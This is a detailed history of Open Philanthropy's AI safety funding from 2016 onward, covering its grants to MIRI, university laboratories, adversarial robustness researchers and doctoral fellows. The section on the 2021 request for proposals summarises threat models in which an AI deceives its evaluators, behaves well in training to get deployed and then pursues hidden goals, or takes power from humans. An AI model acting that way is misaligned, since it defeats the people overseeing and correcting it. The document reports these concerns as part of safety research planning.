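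Dewey said that a 10% chance of significantly reducing a catastrophic risk made him excited to support at least some of the work, especially since other funders were likely to neglect it and MIRI could spend the money immediately. He expected Open Philanthropy's technical grants to do most of their good by increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks. Agent foundations seemed much less useful for that because it appealed to so few AI researchers, and this was his main reason against a larger grant. He concluded that MIRI was already about the right size.

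Dewey's reasoning put theorists at a disadvantage because he counted AI researchers' lack of interest against them twice. He took it as a sign that the theory was unlikely to work and as a reason to expect that funding it would attract few people. Even a theorist who persuaded him that the mathematics was useful could have lost funding to a more popular line of research.

Dewey knew that specialists could overlook good work. He thought MIRI had made a very significant advance in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. But he did not think these factors explained enough of the response from AI researchers, mainly because Open Philanthropy's technical advisers knew both fields well and had similar doubts.

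### The grants from 2017 to 2020

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. This was two and a half times as much per year as the first grant. The main reason was a single, very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. The staff had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. They had also made several more AI safety grants by then, so they worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

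On balance, the technical advisers' opinions still left the funder's staff sceptical of MIRI's research. A machine-learning researcher's review convinced them only that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. The funder gave MIRI's theorists $3.75 million in 2017 largely because that researcher vouched for them. In 2016, its deference to machine-learning researchers had hurt MIRI.

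A separate body, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, set the amounts of the next two grants by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the first as $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant and including money added that November. The second, a renewal in 2020, was $7,703,750, according to Open Philanthropy. Both times, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, so the larger sums do not mean that it had come to think better of the research.

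| Award | General support for MIRI | Period | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee |
| Total | $14,606,250 | | |

Open Philanthropy also recommended $150,000 for a MIRI programme that paid programmers and other technical people while they prepared to move into AI safety. That brings the total to $14,756,250.

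The records of the 2020 grant differ because the money came from more than one source. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists only the $6,243,750 that Good Ventures gave. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was going to give the remaining $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later decided not to go ahead with that partnership, and other funders supplied the money.

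MIRI (2020) calculated that the renewal and the unpaid half of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget. That is nearly three times the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy declined to give in 2016.

Not all of this money went to conceptual work. MIRI could spend general support as it liked, and in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) it planned to spend the year exploring new directions in safety research. This work involved much more software engineering, so the grants from 2017 on paid for engineers as well as mathematicians. MIRI kept most of the new research confidential.

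### Other donors

No other institution gave MIRI nearly as much as Open Philanthropy did. In 2016, shortly before Open Philanthropy's first grant, Blake Borgeson gave MIRI $300,000. In 2020 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations from the effective altruism community, gave $100,000. Together, these last two gifts equalled about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. Jaan Tallinn also supported MIRI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and in 2021 MIRI received large gifts in cryptocurrency.

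Open Philanthropy's caution may have affected how much other donors gave. MIRI had expected to raise between $1.6 million and $2 million in 2016 without Open Philanthropy. Four days before MIRI's end-of-year fundraiser closed, Soares reported that other donors had given only about $1.02 million. Even with Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant, the total was less than MIRI had expected from other donors alone.

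Soares did not know why donations had fallen. He worried that donors might think Open Philanthropy would take over MIRI's funding or wanted them to give less. One critic of MIRI suggested that the published review had made donors less enthusiastic. If any of these explanations is right, the grant partly replaced other money, and the review cost theorists more than the $1 million a year that Open Philanthropy had withheld.

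### Whether money was the limit

A lack of money probably limited MIRI in 2016. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. Dewey also believed that MIRI could expand its theoretical programme with more money, though as far as he knew, MIRI's staff did not think the programme was too small to make steady progress.

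By 2020 MIRI had passed that target. In *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it recalled projecting a budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for the year, roughly three times its spending in 2016. It also reported limited progress on the research it had begun in 2017, which had previously excited its leaders most. According to the update, Soares thought this programme had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI nevertheless described its funding situation as good and did not run a fundraiser that winter. Its leaders lacked a plan they believed in, a problem that the cryptocurrency gifts MIRI received the next year could not solve.

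The failure is weaker evidence about agent foundations, because MIRI was giving up on the newer programme. MIRI's theorists carried on, and the published work it found most interesting that year was mathematical. Scott Garrabrant had developed a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had worked on how an agent should reason when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. More money in 2016 might have produced more work of this kind, or produced it sooner.

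Whether such work makes AI safer remained an open question. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still described the approach as one of the most controversial in AI safety.

### The 2026 dispute over Open Philanthropy's judgement

In 2026 Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher who now works on agent foundations, criticised Open Philanthropy for initially giving MIRI so little. He argued that MIRI's early warnings about AI were strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply, even if its mathematics was hard to assess. He said a funder willing to accept many failures for a few great successes should therefore have given MIRI more money than it could use. He thought Open Philanthropy had instead based its grants on conventional prestige, and that Dewey had deferred to AI researchers who did not yet take the risks seriously.

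Ngo is right that AI researchers' opinions had a lot of influence, especially in Dewey's argument about building the field. But Dewey said the most important evidence on the researchers' side came from Open Philanthropy's own advisers, who did take the risks seriously. Ngo also overstated the importance of the "participation grant" for MIRI's help with the review, which Open Philanthropy said would not have justified the full $500,000. His criticism fits the grants of 2016 and 2017 better than the later ones, since by 2020 Open Philanthropy was paying for more than half of a much larger organisation. Ngo acknowledged that his own field stood to benefit from his argument.

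Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who has long written about AI risk, replied that Ngo trusted MIRI's judgement too much. MIRI had planned to have a small team, with perhaps one philosopher, build an AI that could repeatedly improve itself. Dai argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for that attempt.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He wrote that even if it did, the plan would fail safely because its first step was to solve agent foundations. Dai answered that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and that the first clear retraction he could find came much later. He also said that a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 had told him MIRI was recruiting for a serious push toward general AI. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving toward a more limited system, designed to carry out one decisive task, but did not think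 this changed his point much.

Soares's 2016 request to Open Philanthropy looks more like a research budget than the cost of building an AI. He wanted money for researchers, support staff and reserves, and planned to spend anything beyond that on prizes for open technical questions, up to $5 million. Dai's claim better fits the programme MIRI began in 2017, which relied on engineers and was mostly kept secret. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI throughout that programme, and paid for a larger share of MIRI's budget than it had been willing to cover when MIRI was mainly doing mathematics.

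## Grants to university laboratories

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI's 2016 grant was $500,000 for one year, less than half the Berkeley centre's annual amount. Over the next six years Open Philanthropy funded dozens of other university researchers, most of them in computer science. These grants are consistent with the claim that it favoured people trained in machine learning. Some of the laboratories also planned conceptual work, which fits less well with the idea that it always preferred experiments.

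### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the new centre. His partners included the Berkeley computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, the psychologist Tom Griffiths, and four computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan.

Open Philanthropy expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it. It also thought the centre could let people already in the field spend more time on it, and that a well-funded centre at a major university could help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff were also studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and their impression so far was that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. They chose Russell because he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced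 AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of.

Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but had already committed most of it. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the result, because the decision was months away and few applicants win such grants.

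The staff gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Their own grant came to about $1.1 million a year, so the forecast depended partly on whether Russell could raise nearly as much again from other donors.

The centre's main idea was that machines should learn what people want by observing them, since programmers are bad at writing goals down. One method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number that measures success, and the system looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and works out which reward would explain it.

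Suppose such a system observes a commuter walking to work by a long route through a park. It starts by giving equal probability to two explanations, that she wants to arrive quickly or that she enjoys the park. If it assumes that people pick the route that suits them nine times out of ten, one walk through the park raises the probability that she enjoys it from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. But if she doesn't know about the shorter route, she would walk through the park whatever she wanted, and her route is no evidence of her goals.

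Training a system like this and measuring how well it predicts people's choices is empirical work. But behaviour alone doesn't reveal which choices are mistakes, so researchers also need a theory of how people's actions relate to their goals. The centre's list of possible topics included human inconsistency, the limits of human reasoning, and goals that depend on things a machine can only partly observe, such as "health". It also included explicitly conceptual questions about ideal value systems, trade-offs between people, and whether values stay stable over time. The grant is good evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted AI professors, but it also paid for work on questions that no experiment on a current system could settle.

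Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, a figure updated in April 2024. The renewal, about $2.4 million a year, was slightly more than double the first grant and was meant to expand both research and student training.

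### Stanford, Montreal and other Berkeley laboratories

From 2017 Open Philanthropy also supported individual professors and their students. These were the main grants before 2021:

| Date | Researchers | Amount | Length | Planned work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | 4 years | Reliable machine learning, and goals stated in ordinary language |
| July 2017 | Yoshua Bengio, Montreal; Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, McGill | $2,400,000 | 4 years | AI safety, with an open agenda |
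| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | 4 years | Robots that misbehave because their goals are badly specified |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 | 3 years | Making systems more robust and easier to interpret |
| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Robustness, learning human values and combining people's preferences |

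Liang first received a planning grant of $25,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the staff disagreed with him about which problems were most promising but chose to leave his agenda fairly open. He had already persuaded Dewey that one line of research Dewey had doubted was likely to be useful. The staff hoped to settle other disagreements by talking with him about once a month, if both sides had time. They were "highly confident" that Liang understood and shared their interests and values.

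Open Philanthropy funded safety research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila, which Yoshua Bengio led. Open Philanthropy's staff considered it one of the best academic deep-learning laboratories in the world. *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) explains that many of the most talented machine-learning researchers spent time there before moving to other universities or to companies. Any who became interested in safety could take that interest with them. Bengio's share of the grant was $400,000 a year, the most he thought he could use productively.

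Some technical advisers had reservations about Bengio's research plan, as they had about Liang's. The staff said they would have considered the grant worthwhile even if he had followed that plan exactly. They let him change direction, but expected not to renew the grant if he spent at least half of the money on work they found unpromising.

Open Philanthropy later gave the institute $2 million over two years for AI safety. It also made a separate grant of $237,931 to the institute to study AI consciousness and whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. The smaller grant paid postdoctoral researchers and students at a leading deep-learning laboratory to work on a largely philosophical question.

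The Berkeley grants funded work closer to ordinary machine learning. In Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, Levine and Dragan planned to study how a badly chosen objective can make a robot misbehave. For example, a robot told only to clear a table quickly might sweep the plates onto the floor. Abbeel and Tamar worked with generative models, which learn to produce examples like those in their training data. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* describes systems that classify things, imitate behaviour or learn from rewards. Steinhardt, whose grant appears in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, had been one of the four technical advisers in the review of MIRI, so the people Open Philanthropy funded overlapped with those whose judgement it relied on.

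The first grant to Russell's centre and the five in the table total about $13 million, while MIRI received $14.6 million in general support from 2016 to February 2020. Smaller university grants and doctoral fellowships would raise the academic total, and MIRI spent part of its money on engineers. But by early 2020, one organisation of mostly theorists had received about as much as all these laboratories combined, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for experimentalists.

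### Adversarial robustness

Around 2021, Open Philanthropy made a series of grants for adversarial robustness, the branch of machine learning that studies how to make models behave correctly on inputs designed to make them err. Open Philanthropy called these inputs adversarial examples.

MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A simple program could tell a 3 from an 8 by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight and adding up the results. It would answer 3 if the total was positive and 8 if it was negative. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.1 and one image of a 3 scores +3.

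An attacker who knows the weights can make every pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever lowers the total. If each pixel moves by 0.1, the total could fall by as much as 784 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 7.8. Some pixels can't move in the direction the attacker wants because they are already completely black or white. Even if that rules out half of the change, the total falls by about 3.9, and the program reads the image as an 8, though a person would still see a 3.

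An attacker can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to fool a neural network. The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data with the correct labels. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, a paper from Wieland Brendel's group in Tübingen, tested a different design against attacks that limited the number of pixels changed, the overall size of the change, or the largest change to any one pixel. The paper reports state-of-the-art results under all three limits. Most of the images that still fooled the model had moved toward the point where a person would also hesitate between two digits.

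Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes support for Cihang Xie, which Open Philanthropy dates to January 2021. Several others followed that August, including those in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)* and Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. The eleven grants come to about $5 million:

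| Researcher | University | Amount | Grant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| David Wagner | Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
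| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

At least six of the eleven researchers were early in their careers. Open Philanthropy gave the same brief purpose for funding nearly all of them, robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It did not explain how an image classifier that resists small changes to its input would make advanced AI safer.

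Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to support Dan Boneh of Stanford and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy considered their work on machine-learning security promising because the research examines how models perform in the worst case. Ordinary tests measure average performance, but a model that classifies 99% of images correctly may still fail on every image that an attacker has prepared. Worst-case performance matters if an advanced system could cause a catastrophe with a single bad decision. Methods that keep a model reliable under attack might also help in unexpected situations.

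Even people who did this research were uncertain how far it applied to advanced AI. Robustness was one of Liang's research topics in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy, he thought that researchers could make progress that experiments would confirm, and that the resulting principles were reasonably likely to matter for catastrophic risks, but that the effect on those risks would be "much harder to evaluate".

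A more basic objection is that robustness research usually assumes people know the right answer, such as the digit in an image, and tests whether the model keeps giving it. A very capable system with the wrong goal could resist every small change to its inputs and still do harm. Defenders can reply that the useful part is the habit of searching for bad behaviour, which works for any kind of model. Open Philanthropy's later spending supports this reply to some extent. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, a 2025 request for proposals, lists adversarial machine learning first among five categories. Its topics include "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules, and alternatives to adversarial training. The earlier work on images was at best indirect preparation for these topics.

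Researchers also had reason to doubt some of the defences. In 2022 Brendel's group published a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. The researchers modify the defended model so that it definitely has an adversarial example. If the attack can't find this example, it is too weak, and its failure against the original model doesn't show that the defence works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* reports that the original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check, and describes the field as "riddled with skepticism". Much of the feedback from experiments, which is supposed to give researchers an advantage over theorists, had been wrong.

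### The 2021 request for proposals

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited anyone to propose AI alignment projects that worked with deep-learning systems. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years. Nick Beckstead, who had led the review of MIRI, wrote the request for proposals with Asya Bergal. It was the clearest case of Open Philanthropy limiting funding to empirical or closely related work, since projects in agent foundations were not eligible.

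Beckstead and Bergal explained the limit by the future they had in mind, in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. They thought AI might do most productive work more cheaply than people later this century, and worried that systems with undesirable goals would take power from humans. One way to give a neural network better goals is to have people rate its behaviour, but they described four ways in which this could fail:

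- People may be unable to judge behaviour that is too complex or has consequences too far in the future.
- A system that understands its evaluators may deceive them by doing things that only look good.
- A system may behave well in training, then keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal in a new situation.
- A system with the wrong goal may behave well throughout training so that people will deploy it, and pursue its real goal afterwards.

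The concerns about deception came from conceptual arguments about very capable systems. Beckstead and Bergal took those arguments seriously and looked for people who could study them in neural networks. In the request, they also explained their views on the risks, because they thought researchers who understood those views would do the work more fruitfully.

They accepted projects in four areas. The first was measuring and forecasting risks, for example by studying how a system finds ways to score well without doing what its designers intended. The second was improving human feedback on tasks that are hard to judge, for instance by having an AI assistant point out errors in a long program that a person would miss. The third was interpretability, or working out what a network is computing internally. The fourth covered truthful AI, which avoids saying false things, and honest AI, which accurately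 reports what it believes.

Adversarial robustness was not one of the four areas in the request for proposals, although Open Philanthropy was funding it that same year. Applicants in the fourth area could also do conceptual work by developing definitions and concepts that would help machine-learning research. Applicants did not need a doctorate in machine learning or a university post.

Open Philanthropy published a draft of its request for proposals on AI alignment and asked for comments on the Alignment Forum, a website where both theorists and experimentalists discuss AI safety. According to *Provide feedback on Open Philanthropy's AI alignment RFP*, it was unlikely to add or remove research areas at that stage, so theorists could suggest improvements but had little chance of widening the call. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, the final version, which Bergal posted as abergal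 (2021), lists Steinhardt as a co-author of the area on measuring risks and Owain Evans as a co-author of the one on truthful AI. Both had received grants for AI safety.

Beckstead and Bergal addressed takeoff only indirectly. Under the first area, they wanted to know how risks would develop as systems improved, a question that suits someone who expects gradual progress. They were also interested in risks that might appear suddenly across the world with little time to react. Researchers who expected either a gradual or a sudden takeoff could have written a suitable proposal.

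To guard against relabelling, applicants had to explain on the application form how a successful result would help prevent the failures above or otherwise reduce the chance of AI taking power. Beckstead and Bergal said they would examine these answers critically, and they required a progress report every six months.

Open Philanthropy announced the grants in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first gave the total as $14,459,002. The amount rose to $15,700,072 in a March 2024 update, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* now gives $16,604,737. It names 24 recipients:

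| Research area | Recipients named |
|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 |
| Improving human feedback | 7 |
| Interpretability | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

All of them except Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI worked at a university or similar academic institute. The original list also had 24 names, four of them without an institution. So independent researchers could apply and some won money, but most of the successful applicants were academics. Open Philanthropy did not publish the applications it rejected, so it is unclear how much of this came from its choices and how much from who applied.

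### Students, time and standing

A laboratory grant mostly pays for students. Liang's grant came to about $334,000 a year and supported about three students, or roughly $111,000 per student each year. Levine and Dragan's supported four, at about $91,000 per student each year. These figures also include other research costs. At $100,000 per student each year, the $16.6 million from the 2021 request would support about 80 students for two years if all of it went to them. Even a fraction of that would be a large number for a field whose biggest research group had seven fellows at the end of 2016.

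The grants also secured some of the professors' own time. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda, and Levine and Dragan each promised about 20% of theirs. A professor who spends that much time on safety can supervise students on the subject and judge their work, but still mainly researches something else. Counting all recipients as full-time safety researchers would therefore exaggerate the growth of the field.

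Postdoctoral grants gave researchers time to establish themselves. Open Philanthropy gave Raghunathan $87,829 for robustness work while she was a postdoc at Berkeley. She later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where she could train her own students, and Open Philanthropy gave her another $343,235 there.

Well-known professors could also influence other funders. A program director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of an open letter on AI research priorities from the Future of Life Institute. Russell then argued that one of the agency's calls for research should include language similar to the institute's 2015 call. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over government research programs than it had expected. Workshops were another inexpensive way to gain acceptance. Open Philanthropy spent $6,771 on one about machine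 learning and computer security at a leading machine-learning conference.

Much of the university money arrived late in the period. The 2021 renewal for Russell's centre, the robustness grants and the 2021 request account for about $34 million at their current amounts, and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* adds a $1.5 million renewal for Liang. That is more than twice the amount in the main laboratory grants from 2016 to 2019. But a two-year project that began in 2022 had hardly started by the end of that year. Chaowei Xiao of Arizona State received $200,000 for robustness research in August 2022. About 90% of it remained when he moved to another university, according to a March 2024 update in Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*. The earlier grants were smaller but had more time to affect who was in the field by 2022.

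Some recipients would have worked on safety without Open Philanthropy. Russell was already doing so before the grant, but he didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. The grant probably created the centre, or at least brought it forward, since the National Science Foundation might have paid for it later.

Bengio's interest also came before his grant. In a forum discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been fairly dismissive of the risks three years earlier. The commenter thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another wrote that Bengio's student David Krueger ran safety meetings at the laboratory and had helped to interest Bengio in the subject. These informal recollections suggest that argument and personal contact came before the money. Krueger later moved to Cambridge and received a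 grant through the 2021 request, so a list of grant recipients includes at least one person who was already committed to the field.

The robustness grants probably had less effect on who did the research. Open Philanthropy praised Tramèr for work he was already doing and called its gift to his laboratory "a small nudge" to the wider field. Robustness was an established subject with its own conferences, data and competing methods. Extra money could help a young researcher stay in the subject or hire another student, but researchers who used a safety grant to continue the same experiments had not necessarily adopted the funder's concerns.

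The 2015 competition is the only case where the staff tried to estimate what would have happened without the money. Of the 37 projects, about eight had fallen below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its contribution. Some of these might have gone ahead anyway, because the Future of Life Institute could have made the other grants smaller. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

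## The Open Phil AI Fellowship for doctoral students

From 2018 to 2022 Open Philanthropy paid doctoral students directly through the Open Phil AI Fellowship, in addition to making laboratory grants that reached students through their professors. In his 2017 talk, Dewey said he was "quite bullish" on the idea. He expected much of the best research to come from these students, because they would start thinking about AI risk early in their careers and could explore many different problems. He also thought recruiting them was one of the best ways to prepare if transformative AI came soon. Open Philanthropy had never run such a fellowship, and he expected to work out the details by trial and error.

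### Terms and selection

Each year, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research, and tuition and fees. Support lasted from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the doctorate, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. An incoming student could therefore receive $250,000 on top of tuition and fees, while a student chosen near the end of the second year would get about three years of support.

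Open Philanthropy chose fellows for their "academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning" and their interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), its announcement of the first class, lists these criteria, which stayed the same for all five classes. They did not mention takeoff or require experiments. But only doctoral students in AI or machine learning could apply, so a mathematician at a nonprofit would first have had to enrol in a suitable doctoral programme.

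Fellows had a "broad mandate" to decide which research would do the most good. UCSB GradPost told students that any topic within AI was acceptable. In principle, a fellow with a willing supervisor could have worked on agent foundations. Fellows could also continue ordinary machine-learning research, which removed a reason to relabel it as safety work. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute reserves its doctoral fellowship for research on AI existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. The institute's *PhD Fellows* lists the same $40,000 stipend for students in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the same $10,000 for research.

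Open Philanthropy also wanted the fellows to form a community. It planned one or two gatherings a year where they could discuss their work and meet other researchers with similar interests. It included this plan in its announcements from 2018 to 2021 but left it out in 2022.

The fellowship looked for applicants well outside the existing safety field. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, advertised it on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list and especially encouraged women and members of minorities to apply. Bergal also invited students to apply if they already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community. Rutgers GradFund, the Rutgers University office that helps graduate students find funding, listed the fellowship too, in its own *Open Phil AI Fellowship*.

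### The five classes

Open Philanthropy used the same title for its announcements of the 2019 through 2022 classes. The costs below are its estimates because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Acceptance rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | Under 4% | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | Under 5% | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | Under 3% | $2,300,000 |
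| 2021 | 5 | 397 | 1.3% | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not published | Unknown | $1,840,000 |
| Total | 41 | | | $8,710,000 |

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had chosen four fellows in 2021 but then described five. Good Ventures lists five, at a cost of $1,300,000, so five is probably correct. If there were only four, the programme would have had 40 fellows in total and an acceptance rate of 1% that year. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) gives the cost of the first class as $1,135,000, which is less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Good Ventures' figures for these two classes would bring the programme's total cost to about $8.9 million.

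Either total is only a little more than MIRI's two-year grant of $7.7 million in 2020. The fellowship was a cheap way to support many people. The 2022 class looks especially cheap, at about $167,000 per fellow, but the Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of those fellows.

In the first four years, Open Philanthropy received more than 1,130 applications for 30 places. That is weak evidence of interest in AI risk, because the stipend was good and applicants could work on any AI topic. But the funder had a wide choice of candidates, and could have filled every class with committed safety researchers if enough had applied.

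In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave two AI researchers scholarships that were more explicitly about safety than the fellowship. The scholarships totalled about $159,000 over two years, or roughly $40,000 per person per year, for tuition, living expenses and travel during their degrees. Open Philanthropy described them as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". Unlike the fellowship, which was open to people who might come to share Open Philanthropy's aims, the scholarships went to people who already shared them.

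### What the fellows studied

The announcements briefly describe each fellow's research. In the table below, a fellow counts under "safety" if the description says they wanted AI systems to act safely, or to learn or follow human values or preferences. Of the others, those whose main aims included making systems more robust, reliable, interpretable or fair count under "reliability". Everyone else counts under "other AI research".

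| Class | Safety | Reliability | Other AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2022 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 13 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Felix Berkenkamp counts under safety because he wanted robots to learn safely in uncertain surroundings, although that is a much more ordinary problem than an AI system taking power from humans. Ethan Perez counts under other AI research because his description doesn't mention safety. But he wanted to train systems to answer questions that people cannot, which is close to the problem of judging difficult work that Open Philanthropy included in its 2021 request for proposals.

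Twelve of the fifteen people in the safety column wrote explicitly about safe or aligned AI. The other three wrote about learning people's values, preferences or goals. Very few mentioned AI far beyond present systems. Erik Jenner, in the 2022 class, wanted methods that could work for "arbitrarily powerful future AI systems", and Lauro Langosco, in the same class, defined alignment as a problem about generally intelligent systems.

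None of the 41 described mainly conceptual safety work. Tan Zhi-Xuan came fairly close, combining AI, philosophy and cognitive science to study how a machine could infer human goals, but this work included building software for reasoning about models of people. Jenner and Johannes Treutlein planned both theoretical and practical work. Several others, including Clare Lyle and Daniel Kunin, did mathematical research on how neural networks learn, which is theory about existing methods and has little in common with MIRI's study of idealised agents.

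The fellowship fits the claim that Open Philanthropy favoured people with training in machine learning, since it admitted only people with such training. It is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy preferred experiments, since theorists may rarely have applied. Even a student whom Open Philanthropy allowed to pursue an unusual theoretical idea could have had good reasons to choose something else, because doctoral students need a supervisor and usually need to publish in places where machine-learning researchers judge the work.

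Only seven of the thirty fellows chosen before 2022 count as safety researchers. When someone in an online discussion called the fellows early-career AI safety researchers, an Open Philanthropy employee named Catherine replied that most of them were not. This was presumably Catherine Olsson, who investigated the 2020 grant with Dewey.

Eight of the eleven fellows in the 2022 class count under safety, compared with fewer than a quarter of fellows in earlier years. This is partly because the Future of Life Institute shared the costs of five fellows, all of whom count under safety, as the terms of its own fellowship would suggest. But three of the other six do too, which is still a higher share than in earlier years. That difference could be chance, since the numbers are small. Open Philanthropy may also have become more interested in explicit safety work, or more students may have been doing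 such work by then.

### What fellows did afterwards

Aditi Raghunathan was in her second year at Stanford when she joined the first class of fellows. She wanted to make machine-learning systems provably reliable, especially against attackers. Her supervisor was Percy Liang, whose laboratory Open Philanthropy already supported. She continued to work on robustness after her doctorate, with further grants from Open Philanthropy. She had chosen the subject before she received the fellowship, though the fellowship may have helped her stay in it.

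Noam Brown, also in the 2018 class, was already well known for building Libratus, the first AI system to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and had won a best-paper award at a leading machine-learning conference. He researched strategy in games where players have hidden information. He later joined OpenAI, where his work on models that reason at length before they answer is better known for improving AI's capabilities than its safety.

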